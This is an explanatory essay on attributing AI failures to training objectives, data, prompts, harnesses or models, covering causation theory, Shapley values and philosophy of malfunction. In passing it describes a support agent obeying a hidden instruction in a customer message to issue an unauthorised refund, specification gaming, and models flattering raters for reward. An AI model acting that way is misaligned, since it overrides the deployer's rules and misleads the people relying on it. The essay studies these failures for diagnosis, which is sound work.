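# Assigning an AI failure to the objective, the training data, the prompt or the model

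## How is an AI output produced, and what does it mean to blame one part?

Failure attribution means finding out which part of an AI system caused a bad output. Most of these systems are large language models, which produce text one small piece at a time, or products built around them, such as chatbots, coding assistants, and agents that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. When one of these products states a falsehood or does damage, different people blame the goal of the model's training, the text it learned from, the instructions it was given, the model as a whole, or the company that deployed it. The answer matters because the repairs differ, and a business that can rewrite an instruction in an afternoon can't retrain a model that another company owns.

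A model's developer is the organisation that trains it, and its deployer is the organisation that puts it to use and chooses its instructions, tools and permissions. Sometimes one company is both. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists five components that shape a language model's behaviour (data, training goal, network architecture, surrounding system and context) and observes that surprising behaviour rarely has just one cause. This is true, but it does little to help someone decide what to fix.

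### From training text to a refund promise

Take an invented case. A lamp shop exchanges faulty goods but never gives refunds. It puts a chatbot on its website, a customer asks about a lamp she has gone off, and the chatbot writes: "You can return it within 30 days for a full refund." Measured against the shop's own policy, that is an error. (Other standards are possible, and they don't always agree.)

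The sentence has a long history. The developer first trains the model on a very large body of text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Training then adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, which is the pretraining objective:

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, T for the length of the text, and xₜ for the actual token at position t. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual token, averaged over the whole text. A probability of 0.9 for the right token gives a loss of about 0.1 for that token, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. In CSET's example, a model that confidently continues "to be or not to" with "the" has a high loss, and the update makes "be" more likely next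 time. The formula has no term for whether a statement, about lamps or anything else, is true. A 30-day refund is a common offer on shop websites, so a model that gives such a sentence a high probability does well on the objective.

The training data determine what the formula leaves open, since different text makes different continuations likely. Fine-tuning is all the later training that shapes behaviour. The developer shows the model example answers, or uses reinforcement learning, in which a score called a reward strengthens some kinds of answer and weakens others. Where fine-tuning has taught nothing in particular, the model keeps the habits it learned from predicting text, which are called its pretraining prior.

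Developers also write down how they want a model to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one such written specification. OpenAI wrote it mainly for people to read, and usually aims it up to three months ahead of what its models do. It includes a scheme for settling conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, from companies that build on its models, and from users. (OpenAI calls those companies developers. In the vocabulary above they are deployers.)

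The remaining links operate when someone uses the system. The deployer writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that customers normally don't see. The user types a request. Tools such as a search function add documents. Together these make up the prompt, which is everything the model receives before it answers. Serving software passes the prompt to the model, picks tokens from the probabilities the model returns, and trims conversations that grow too long. The refund promise could come from a fault in any of these links.

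| Link | Who controls it | A fault that would produce the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining objective | Developer | The model has read nothing about this shop, and a refund offer is the likeliest continuation |
| Training data | Developer, and whoever wrote the text | The data include an old copy of the shop's returns page |
| Fine-tuning | Developer, and the raters it hires | Raters marked pleasing replies above accurate ones |
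| Written specification | Developer | The document has a rule about settling complaints quickly and none about making promises for a company |
| System prompt | Deployer | An employee pasted in last year's policy |
| User request | User | The customer writes "please confirm my 30-day refund", and the reply goes along with it |
| Tools | Deployer, or the tool's supplier | The search function returns the policy of a branch abroad |
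| Serving software | Whoever runs the servers | The software trims the prompt, and the "no refunds" line is in the part it drops |

Nobody could tell these eight faults apart by reading the chatbot's sentence. InfoQ (2025) reports a case similar to the one in the last row. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude had become worse, and the company traced the complaints to three infrastructure bugs. The bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause.

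### The trigger and the disposition

"What caused the promise?" can be a question about the trigger, which is whatever in the situation set off this output, whether the prompt, the model or the surroundings. It can also be a question about the disposition, which is the model's tendency to answer like that, and which stage of training produced it.

Suppose the shop changes only the model and the promises stop. "It was the model" is then a good answer about the trigger, and the shop can act on it. But it doesn't explain the disposition, because the objective, the data and the fine-tuning produced the model, and the developer still doesn't know which of them to change. In many arguments about AI failures, the two sides seem to disagree because one is talking about the trigger and the other about the disposition.

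A case from April 2026 involved both training and the prompt. CSET reports that two fine-tuning processes compounded each other and made OpenAI's GPT models mention goblins strangely often, and that leaked system prompts contained the instruction "Never talk about goblins…". Such an instruction can keep goblins out of one product, but it doesn't remove the model's underlying tendency, which would reappear for any deployer who left the instruction out.

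OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from its specification, and all four concern the model's disposition. Training may lag behind a new version of the specification, or accidentally teach something contrary to it. Training also can't cover every situation that arises in use. Finally, a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. An earlier version of the specification (OpenAI, 2025) also lists harm that results when an assistant follows a harmful instruction. In that case, the request is the trigger and the disposition is ordinary obedience, which is what people usually want from an assistant.

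Evidence about triggers is much easier to get. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the company's investigation of complaints, in the spring of 2026, that its coding product had declined. The company found three changes, none of them to the models' training. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from any session that had once sat idle for more than an hour, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had acted as it did. And a new line in the system prompt limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Developers who used the same models through Anthropic's programming interface, without the product, saw no decline. So users who said the model had got worse were wrong about the trigger. But Anthropic added the 25-word line because its newest model, Opus 4.7,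 tended to be verbose, so even here a disposition was an earlier cause.

To test a claim about the disposition in the same way, a developer would have to retrain the model with other data or another objective. The 2019 paper *Who's responsible?* proposes a formal way to divide credit for a model's performance between the learning algorithm and the training data. For a large language model, each such comparison can require another expensive training run, which is one reason claims about dispositions usually have weaker evidence.

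### The but-for test

Anthropic found the harmful prompt line by removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. It used a broader set of evaluations than it had before release, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Removing lines this way applies the but-for test, a test of whether the error would still have happened if one part had been different and the rest the same. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes it as the standard test in law and shows where it fails.

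One problem with the but-for test is that it counts too many things as causes. Without the customer's question or the electricity supply, there would have been no refund promise. People don't call either one the cause, because neither was unusual. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, therefore adds considerations of normality to the definition of a cause. This helps, but someone still has to decide what counts as normal for a system prompt or a model.

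A better-known problem with the but-for test is that it can miss real causes. For example, the shop's system prompt might contain last year's policy while the search function returns the same outdated page. Either document is enough to produce the promise, so correcting only one would not prevent it. The test therefore gives the absurd result that neither document caused the promise.

Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, proposed a remedy in 2001. It lets the investigator change something else first and then apply the but-for test. If the search function had returned the current policy, the stale line in the prompt would have decided the outcome, so the line counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, so does the stale page. Without limits, this method would make nearly anything a cause, so the definition restricts which changes are allowed. Halpern's stricter 2015 version lets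 the investigator hold other facts at their actual values but not change them. Under that version, the two documents together are the cause, and each is only part of it. This verdict is more useful to a shop that wants the promises to stop, because the shop has to correct both documents.

In a variant of this case, the chatbot searches only when the system prompt contains no answer. On the day in question, it found last year's policy in the prompt and did not search. Without that line, it would have searched, found the stale page and made the same promise, so the but-for test again does not count the line as a cause. Halpern's textbook version has two children, Suzy and Billy, throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Halpern's method is to hold fixed what really happened. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and with that held fixed, the bottle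 would have stayed whole without Suzy's throw. In the shop's case, no search result reached the model. With that held fixed, the chatbot would not have made the promise without the line, so the line was the cause, rather than the stale page.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses the standard terms for these patterns, which are overdetermination when both routes operate and preemption when one route prevents the other from operating. An investigator needs a record of what the model read to tell them apart.

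### Degrees of responsibility

"Cause" is a yes-or-no word, and people often want a quantity. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of a part for an outcome as

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the part decisive. If a part isn't a cause at all, its degree is 0. Their example is an election. When a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive as things stand, so k = 0 and the degree is 1. When she wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, which gives each voter 1/6. In the shop with two stale documents each has a degree of 1/2, and a third stale copy somewhere in the prompt would bring all of them down to 1/3.

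The formula measures how much backup a cause had, so its values are not shares of a total. For example, the degrees of eleven voters at 1/6 each add up to more than 1. If a failure needs both a vague prompt and a weak model, each is decisive and has degree 1.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility because blame depends on what someone knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The man with that rifle has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, which is the responsibility each should have expected to bear. Similarly, an employee who pastes in an expired policy is fully responsible, in this technical sense, for the refund promise, but his degree of blame depends on whether he knew, or ought to have known, that the policy had expired. Legal responsibility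 raises further questions.

### When two parts fail together

Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same chatbot may promise a refund in one conversation and not in the next. The but-for question then concerns rates. Suppose the shop tests two system prompts, one vague and one clear, with two models, and counts how often each combination promises a refund:

| | Model A | Model B |
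|---|---|---|
| Vague prompt | 40% | 3% |
| Clear prompt | 2% | 1% |

The shop has been running the vague prompt with model A. One employee rewrites the prompt, sees the rate fall from 40% to 2%, and reports that the prompt accounted for 38 points. A colleague keeps the vague prompt, replaces the model, sees the rate fall to 3%, and reports that the model accounted for 37 points. Both measured correctly, but their figures add up to 75 points, while making both changes lowers the rate by only 39 points, from 40% to 1%.

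They have counted the same points twice. With model B, the vague prompt raises the error rate by 2 points, from 1% to 3%. With the clear prompt, switching from model B to model A raises it by 1 point, from 1% to 2%. The other 36 points appear only when the vague prompt is used with model A. This is an interaction, an error that two parts produce together and neither produces alone.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a common way to divide such a total. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes several uses of it for measuring responsibility. The method makes the changes in every possible order and averages how much each change contributes across those orders. If the shop changes the prompt first, the prompt gets 38 points and the model gets the remaining 1. If it changes the model first, the model gets 37 and the prompt gets 2. The prompt's average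 is (38 + 2)/2 = 20 and the model's is (37 + 1)/2 = 19, which sum to the total of 39.

The method splits the 36 shared points equally by a rule of fairness, not an experimental finding. *Shapley Sets* (2023) objects to this rule using the formula X₁ + 2X₂X₃, where all three inputs go from 0 to 1. The Shapley value credits each input with 1. Yet setting X₂ or X₃ back to 0 lowers the result by 2, twice the effect of X₁, so the paper proposes crediting X₂ and X₃ as a group. For the shop, that means reporting 2 points for the prompt, 1 for the model and 36 for the combination. This is more useful to the manager than "20 and 19" because it shows that either repair alone would nearly fix the problem. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) raises another objection for cases where the parts are people or agents who share a task, which is that whoever contributes most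 to the work may get most of the blame.

Shapley values and degrees of responsibility can also differ. *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* (2022) describes a server that crashes when its load reaches 0.9. Three inputs, adding loads of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, all switch on, and the server crashes. The largest input would have been enough by itself, and so would the two smaller ones together. The Shapley value, which averages each input's effect over every order in which they could switch on, assigns two thirds of the blame to the largest input and a sixth to each of the others. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives all three the same degree of responsibility, 1/2, because each would become decisive if one other input were switched off.

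Double counting can also occur among the steps of a single run. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, considers a support agent that reads a customer message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the money and writes a polite confirmation. The step that issues the money is the wrong one to blame, because it only carries out the decision made in the step before. Shah uses resampling, which keeps the run fixed up to a chosen step, lets the model decide again from there many times, and measures how often the bad outcome returns. When a failure needs two bad steps, holding one of them bad makes the other look fully responsible, so the single-step effects add up to about 2 instead of 1. On an artificial test case with a known answer, Shah's Shapley estimate assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps that caused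 the failure and about 0 to a step that didn't. This shows that the arithmetic works when the cause has been planted, but failures in real agents are more complicated.

### Compared with what?

The figures 20 and 19 also depend on a choice that is easy to miss. Why model B, and why that clear prompt? Let model C be a close relative of A that promises refunds in 38% of conversations with the vague prompt and 2% with the clear one. Let there also be a half-clear prompt, which gives 30% with A and 3% with B. The same calculation then yields:

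| What the shop compares its system with | Points to explain | Prompt's share | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear prompt, model B | 39 | 20 | 19 |
| Clear prompt, model C | 38 | 37 | 1 |
| Half-clear prompt, model B | 37 | 5 | 32 |

The shop's failure is the same in every row. A developer defending model A would prefer the comparison with C, a deployer defending its prompt would prefer the one with the half-clear prompt, and both could report their numbers accurately. An attribution is therefore incomplete unless it names the alternative it compares against and justifies choosing it, for instance by arguing that a competent deployer would have written the clear prompt.

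Several groups have measured how much an agent's score depends on its model and how much on its harness, the software that assembles what the model reads, runs its tool calls, and controls when the agent retries or stops. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, tested three models in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. The variance due to the harness was 7.8 times the variance due to the model. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) found that the model mattered more. Scores for twelve models in one harness spanned 16.8 points, while changing the harness under a fixed model gave spreads of only 4.9 to 7.2. The two studies used different tasks, but they also chose their models differently. Zhang and colleagues picked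 three that were close together on a coding leaderboard, so changing the model was likely to make little difference.

Even the size of the interaction depends on the question. *MedicalHarness* (2026) uses the usual statistical definition, in which the interaction is what remains of a pair's score after subtracting the average effects of its model and its harness. By that definition, the interaction accounts for about 30% of the variation in the shop's four percentages. Measured from the failing combination, it was 36 points out of 39. The second figure is more useful for investigating a failure, because the first describes the whole grid, including three combinations that work fairly well.

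A real grid with a failure as lopsided as the shop's comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*. On ClawMark, a benchmark of workflows that run over several simulated days, the mean scores out of 100 were:

| | Kimi K2.7 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pi CLI harness | 11.93 | 62.58 |
| OpenCode harness | 70.36 | 69.62 |

Kimi in Pi scored 57.7 points below MiniMax in OpenCode. Changing only the harness raises the score by 58.4 points, slightly more than the whole gap, and changing only the model raises it by 50.7. The Shapley split attributes 32.7 points of the gap to the harness and 25.0 to the model, but it hides an interaction of 51.4 points, the amount by which the two separate gains together exceed the gap. These results don't justify calling Kimi a weak model, since it beats MiniMax in OpenCode. Pi isn't simply a bad harness either, since Kimi in Pi had the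 best score of all twelve combinations on AgentSkillOS, another benchmark in the same study.

The grid traced the failure to the pairing of Kimi and Pi but did not show what goes wrong between them. In 40.5% of the Kimi–Pi runs, the model said in its reasoning that it would take an action, but its response contained neither a tool call nor visible text. This never happened in OpenCode. Within Pi, however, runs with this fault scored less than 1.3 points below those without it, so the 58-point gap must have some other cause.

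Interactions also affect whether systems follow rules, which is closer to the lamp shop's problem. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models against banking conduct rules. Qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant of the four when a reviewing step checked its work (93.6% of cases) and the least compliant when it could reach the policy only by searching for it (82.1%). This evidence is suggestive, because a test of whether harness effects differ between models fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07).

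Small differences in any of these grids may be due to chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues in which the scores from ten reruns of one model in one harness, with nothing changed, spread over 2.2 to 6.0 points. If the lamp shop had tested each combination on 100 conversations, the difference between 40% and 2% would be large enough to trust. The difference between 3% and 1% would be only three refund promises against one, and the prompt's lead of 20 to 19 would be too small to show that it had the larger effect.

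## What makes an output an error?

Whether an output is an error depends on the standard used to judge it. The lamp shop counted refund promises as errors because it never gives refunds. A shop that does give them could run the same chatbot, get the same sentence and be satisfied with it.

People who argue about an AI failure often don't say which standard they are applying, and at least five are in use. They may judge an output by whether it had a low prediction loss, is true, is what the developer intended, agrees with the written specification, or is what the user asked for. The same output can meet some of these standards and fail others.

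### One sentence, five standards

If someone types the opening of an old self-help book, "As every scientist knows, we use about", into a model that has been pretrained but not fine-tuned, the model might continue with "10% of our brains". This matches the book's text exactly, but it is a popular falsehood, since healthy people use all of their brain.

The model did well on prediction loss. Suppose that nine in ten texts with this opening continue with "10" and the rest with "100". A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of about 0.33 on that token. A model that reversed these probabilities, favouring the true answer, would average 2.08.

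A false output is an error by the standard of truth if it counts as a statement, which isn't obvious. An actor who speaks a false line on stage hasn't lied, and a program that continues someone else's text may be in a similar position.

The developer's intention depends on what the model is for. A developer who wanted a faithful text predictor would not count the sentence about brains as an error. But most developers pretrain a model because they eventually want an assistant, and CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning* describes next-word prediction as "a powerful, though far from perfect, proxy" for giving a sensible response to any prompt. Measured against that aim, the sentence is an error, though one the developer expects at this stage and hopes to train away. Intentions are also hard to specify. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 paper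 on learning what users want from data, acknowledges that some intentions may have no simple, exact formal statement.

A written specification might forbid false statements, allow faithful continuations of a text, or mention neither. For unmentioned cases, *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) proposes the rule that a use nobody foresaw counts as an error only if the specification explicitly forbids it. The paper compares two uses from 2000 that no specification mentioned. A Japanese pensioner, Tatsuo Horiuchi, began painting pictures with Excel's drawing tools, and a student in Manila, Onel de Guzman, wrote the ILOVEYOU virus in Visual Basic. Excel's developers later released better drawing tools, while the rules for macros (small programs inside documents) changed to block the virus's successors. The paper's rule works well for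 the paintings. But people clearly use some other standard as well, because the rule implies that the virus was no error until somebody wrote a prohibition, by which time it had affected a tenth of the computers on the internet.

Whether the output is an error then depends on what the user wants. An editor restoring a water-damaged copy of the book wants its original words, so "100%" would be wrong. A pupil who types in the same opening to finish some homework wants the fact, so "100%" would be right. The prompt and output are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them alone whether the model failed.

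The developer and the user can also disagree about whether a picture is an error. Buda and colleagues ran 64 tests on Microsoft's Bing Image Creator between August 2024 and May 2025. For "A person holding a spoon" and "A person holding a fork", it produced realistic and varied people. For "A person holding a knife", the pictures they show contain cartoon characters with wooden spoons, including a tomato. When they added "in the kitchen", the pictures became realistic again. They suspect that an automatic measure against violent or biased images had affected the earlier results. They call a conflict with the user's instruction an instruction miscomputation, and a failure to carry out the designer's intention an implementation miscomputation. They count the tomato picture as both. But a designer whose main concern was avoiding violent pictures might be satisfied with it, and then only the user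 would object.

Some people also want the right output to have the right basis. Buda and colleagues discuss a well-known image classifier that learned to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, because the wolves in its training pictures often stood in snow. Its answers were good on similar pictures, but they call its reliance on snow an error of justification. The objection is to how the classifier decides, so it applies even when the answers are correct.

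### Turing's two kinds of error

Turing (1950) thought that people who said machines can't make mistakes had confused two kinds of error. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An error of conclusion can arise only when someone attaches a meaning to the machine's output, and it occurs when the machine types a false sentence or equation. A machine that is working as designed can still make errors of conclusion, for example by repeatedly typing "0 = 1".

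The sentence about brains is an error of conclusion. A technician could examine every chip in the data centre and find nothing to repair.

Buda and colleagues, like several other philosophers of computing, equate errors of conclusion with failures of design. Turing's text doesn't quite support this. One of his examples is a machine that draws conclusions by scientific induction, and he says we must expect such a method to go wrong occasionally. A sound method can reach a false conclusion from good evidence. Language models also generalise from examples, so a false output alone doesn't prove that the design was bad.

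Turing also describes a machine that should give some wrong answers. In his imitation game, a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. The interrogator could identify the machine by how accurately it does sums, so a properly programmed machine would make deliberate mistakes. Someone marking the sums with an answer key would count those mistakes as errors, but the programmer intended them and would consider a perfect score an error. Turing adds that a mechanical fault would probably show up as an unsuitable choice of which mistake to make.

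### Ideal, design and revealed specification

Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind introduced a more practical scheme in 2018, which describes the same system in three ways. The ideal specification is what people want the system to do. The design specification is what they build it from, such as a loss or a reward. The revealed specification is the description that fits what the system does in practice. CSET uses the same three specifications to explain how a machine-learning system can have the wrong objective.

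In the example, the developer wants sensible and true answers, trains the model to minimise a loss on text, and gets the answer "10% of our brains". This behaviour matches the design, but the design differs from the ideal, and a developer who only checks that training went well will miss that difference.

| Failure | Where the gap lies |
|---|---|
| The pretrained model repeats a popular falsehood that its training text also contains | Between ideal and design |
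| Specification gaming: the system scores well on the objective as written while defeating its purpose | Between ideal and design |
| The written specification omits a case that matters | Between ideal and design |
| A model with too little training writes garbled sentences | Between design and revealed |
| Goal misgeneralisation: the training feedback was correct, but the system pursues the wrong aim in new situations | Between design and revealed |
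| A hardware fault corrupts the output | Between design and revealed |

Goal misgeneralisation fits its row only if the design covers the new situations. A reward formula may cover them, since anyone can calculate it for a case that never came up in training. A set of labelled examples doesn't define the correct output for cases outside the set, so behaviour in those cases can depart only from the ideal.

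Scoring a bad output on the design objective often shows whether the objective or the system is at fault. A high score means that the objective is wrong, and a low score means that the system failed to meet it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds this test into a set of small simulated environments. The agent receives a reward, and the researchers keep a second measure of performance that the agent never sees. Where the two measures differ, the environment poses a specification problem; where they agree and the agent still does badly, it poses a robustness problem. Outside a simulation, nobody has a formula for the hidden measure, so people have to judge the outputs themselves.

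DeepMind (2020) concluded that when an agent exploits a loophole instead of stacking Lego blocks properly, the cause is a misspecified task, not a flaw in the learning algorithm. The company called such behaviour, known as specification gaming, a good sign because the agent had found a new way to reach the objective it was given.

The scheme also applies to parts that the developer doesn't control. In the lamp shop, the owner's ideal is a chatbot that promises no refunds. If an employee has pasted last year's policy, which allowed refunds, into the system prompt, the prompt is the shop's design specification, and a chatbot that offers refunds is following it. The shop has a gap between ideal and design, but the developer doesn't, because the developer wanted a model that follows system prompts.

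### Can software malfunction?

All of this assumes that a system is for something. Ruth Millikan, a philosopher of biology and language, explained this in the 1980s with the idea of a proper function, which is roughly the effect that explains why things of a certain kind were copied and kept. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but there are hearts today because earlier hearts pumped, so pumping is their proper function. A heart that has stopped still has that function. Millikan thought that the members of every functional category "can always be defective". *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) quotes the passage in order to dispute it.

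Her claim is harder to apply to software, because a program can go wrong at several levels. *Miscomputation* (Fresco and Primiero, 2013) classifies these failures by level. Suppose the lamp shop also has a program, with no AI in it, that prints the last day a customer can exchange a lamp.

| Level | What someone decides there | An error at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | What the program should do | The owner asks for 30 days from purchase, but the shop's policy counts from delivery |
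| Design | The method | The designer treats every month as having 30 days |
| Implementation | The code | The programmer types a minus sign for a plus |
| Execution | Nothing; the machine runs the code | A faulty memory chip changes a digit |

Only the last row is a malfunction as people usually understand the word, and Fresco and Primiero argue that it is just one type of miscomputation among several. (Their full scheme has more levels, and also separates misunderstandings between people from badly formulated requirements and from errors of syntax.)

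Joe Dewhurst replied in 2014 that the other three rows aren't miscomputations. A computer transforms digits by the rules in its program, so if the programmer mistakenly typed a minus sign and the computer subtracts, the programmer erred and the computer computed correctly. He still counted the last row as a miscomputation then, but in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (2020) he rejects that one too. His example is a logic gate that adds two input voltages and switches on above a threshold. Each input is 0 or 5 volts. With a threshold of 7 volts, the gate needs both inputs, so it computes AND. If wear lowers the threshold to 3 volts, one input is enough, and it computes OR. Dewhurst agrees that the worn gate has malfunctioned, but he denies that it has miscomputed, because it correctly follows the rule in its new physical structure.

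Dewhurst doesn't mind if people keep using "miscomputation" loosely, but he rightly points out that a programming error and a worn-out gate need different repairs, and calling both "miscomputation" hides which repair is needed. He also allows that some misrepresentations might count as miscomputations on the view that computing always involves representing something. A language model's outputs are sentences about things like brains and refunds, so anyone who holds that view might count many of the cases people complain about as miscomputations.

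Floridi and colleagues reach a position close to Dewhurst's by a different route. They divide malfunctions into two kinds. An item dysfunctions when it performs its function less reliably or effectively than one can justifiably expect of its type, like a cracked windscreen wiper that leaves streaks. It misfunctions when it does its job but has a harmful side effect that comparable items avoid. They cite a film camera that took good pictures but could burn the photographer.

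Two copies of a program contain the same instructions, so one can be less reliable than the other only if the hardware or some other program is at fault. A single copy therefore can't dysfunction. If every copy fails because the programmer meant to multiply x by y but typed x + y, each copy still adds correctly, and Floridi and colleagues say that the fault is a design error for which only the designer is responsible. A whole type of program can misfunction, but only in comparison with another. They imagine a version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever someone types in English, switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text. If another word processor offers the same functions without the restarts, that version of Word misfunctions in what they call a loose sense.

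The argument needs a designer who controls what the program does. De Haas and Houkes (2025) object in *Can't software malfunction?* that modern software doesn't give anyone such control, because programs depend on other programs and on the machines that run them. For example, a 2008 update to the computer game *EVE Online* used a file with the same name as boot.ini, a file Windows needed to start, and several thousand computers wouldn't start afterwards. Floridi and colleagues blame the design of the update. According to Buda and colleagues, de Haas and Houkes put some of the blame on the Windows engineers for letting a game interfere with the file. So even when people wrote the code by hand, calling a failure a design error may not identify whose design was at fault.

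### What is a trained network for?

A language model is a good test of the argument because nobody wrote its behaviour down line by line. The part about copies still holds, since every copy of the lamp shop's model A contains the same numbers. If one copy promises refunds in 40% of conversations under the vague prompt, the others do too, and none is less reliable than its type. When Claude's quality varied between platforms in the summer of 2025, the cause was in the serving infrastructure, where Floridi and colleagues would have looked for it.

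The part about design errors does worse. In the multiplication program, anyone can point to the plus sign. No one typed "we use 10% of our brains" into the model's numbers. Buda and colleagues conclude that a trained model has no functional specification of its own, because its function emerges when the developer runs a training procedure on data. They keep the label "design error" for faults in the data or the procedure. Errors of prediction and justification belong to the trained model, and some errors of prediction will occur even if everybody does their job well. They write the answer that the model should give as

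Y = F(X) + ε

where F(X) is the part of the answer that the input X determines and ε is the effect of everything the input leaves out. If two customers send the shop identical messages but one wants a refund and the other an exchange, no model can reliably guess which is which from the message. One can call the wrong guess a design error only by giving up the idea that a designer did something wrong.

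Floridi and colleagues don't call it a malfunction when a well-made anti-aircraft missile sometimes misses, because they judge the missile by its capacity. By the same reasoning, a model that answers 98% of questions correctly isn't malfunctioning when it gets one wrong. This reasoning is sound, and it means an output can be an error even when no part of the system is broken. An investigator who starts from a bad output may therefore have no defective part to find.

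"On Malfunctioning Software" claims that a whole type of software can't dysfunction, but its discussion of cameras weakens that claim. If every camera of one model failed to take pictures, the paper would normally call the model badly designed, but it allows that the model could also be called dysfunctional compared with cameras in general. Likewise, a language model that is much worse at answering questions than other assistants dysfunctions as an assistant, even though all its copies are equally bad. The result of such a comparison can also change over time. For a side effect to count as a misfunction, it must be avoidable without extraordinary effort, and the paper predicts that attitudes to car exhaust will change as cleaner cars become common. Similarly, a habit of repeating popular myths could pass as normal while every model has it and become a defect once some don't.

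But nobody can say that a model does its job badly without knowing what the job is. Millikan's idea suggests that training itself might define the job, since training keeps whatever worked. There are three candidates for what "worked" means.

The loss is the most direct candidate for the source of the model's function. Pretraining adjusted the model's weights to lower the loss, so the model has a habit of writing "10%" because that helped it predict text. If this gives the model its function, then repeating the myth is part of that function. Millikan's account doesn't fit exactly, because training calculates each change, whereas evolution copies variants and keeps those that survive.

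Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning replaces the loss with a reward. The model then develops habits because they earned reward, which raters may have given for accuracy, friendliness or length. If functioning properly means doing what earned reward, a model that flatters its raters is functioning properly, and so is one that games its specification.

The third candidate for a model's function is the use for which people selected it. Turing described something similar when he proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Today's developers also try several versions of a model and release the one they judge best. If they judge the versions by how well they answer questions, answering questions could count as the released model's function.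 But this selection is much coarser than training, because developers choose among only a few finished models, while the loss or the reward shaped every parameter in each of them.

All three processes happened, and each partly explains why the model is as it is. Training therefore gives the model more than one function, and these functions conflict much as the five standards did. Choosing between them requires deciding which matters, and the history of training doesn't determine that.

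A model's behaviour can't settle which of its outputs are errors, if the philosopher and logician Saul Kripke is right. He gave the argument in a 1984 lecture, and *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs it from a transcript. We say that a calculator multiplies, but this can't be true because it gives the right product for every pair of numbers, since its memory is limited and it will break down one day. Another function, "nultiplication", gives the product when the inputs are smaller than some number N and gives zero otherwise. If N is larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe, everything the calculator will ever do fits both functions.

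Malfunction is a relation between an object and a program that someone has in mind, not a physical property of the object. If the calculator somehow received two gigantic numbers and gave zero, it would be malfunctioning as a multiplier but working correctly as a nultiplier. So we can't show that it is a multiplier by saying it would give the product of larger numbers if it had enough memory and never malfunctioned, because that assumes we already know what it should compute. People don't notice this problem with ordinary calculators because they know what the makers intended, but they would have no way to tell whether an object that fell from the sky was malfunctioning.

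Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied to the argument that the standard account of what it is to compute a function can avoid the circle. Burgess uses Kripke's reasoning in a way that conflicts with Millikan, holding that a heart produced by natural selection moves blood but isn't *for* moving blood, since nobody designed it. If so, the loss alone gives a network no purpose, and any purpose it has comes from the people who built it.

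Two functions can both fit a network's training data and still give different answers to ordinary questions. Suppose that during fine-tuning the raters only marked answers to questions they knew well. "Say what is true" and "say what the raters believe" then both fit every mark they gave. Someone later asks how much of the brain we use, and most of the raters believed the myth that it is 10%. If the model answers "10%", it is wrong under the first function and right under the second. Further tests can show which function the model's behaviour follows, but deciding which one it ought to follow requires consulting the developer's intention or another standard outside the model.

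### When the standard itself is wrong

The right repair for an error depends on whether a suitable procedure was carried out badly or the procedure itself was unsuitable, a distinction Primiero draws in *A Taxonomy of Errors for Information Systems*. Bad execution can usually be corrected within the existing method. An unsuitable procedure needs a redesign, even if it is carried out well, because restarting it won't reveal where it went wrong. Primiero describes the result of an unsuitable procedure as wrong certainty and the result of bad execution as partial uncertainty.

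A developer who treats the second kind of problem as the first can make the pretrained model repeat the myth more often. Suppose an early version gives "10" a probability of 0.6 and "100" a probability of 0.4, for an average loss of 0.55 on that token. The developer notices that the model repeats the myth, decides that it needs more training, and trains it further on the same text. The probability of "10" rises to 0.9, its frequency in the text, and the average loss falls to 0.33. The training charts show an improvement, but the model now repeats the myth in nine cases out of ten instead of six. The same retraining would have been the correct repair in the case of the editor with the damaged book.

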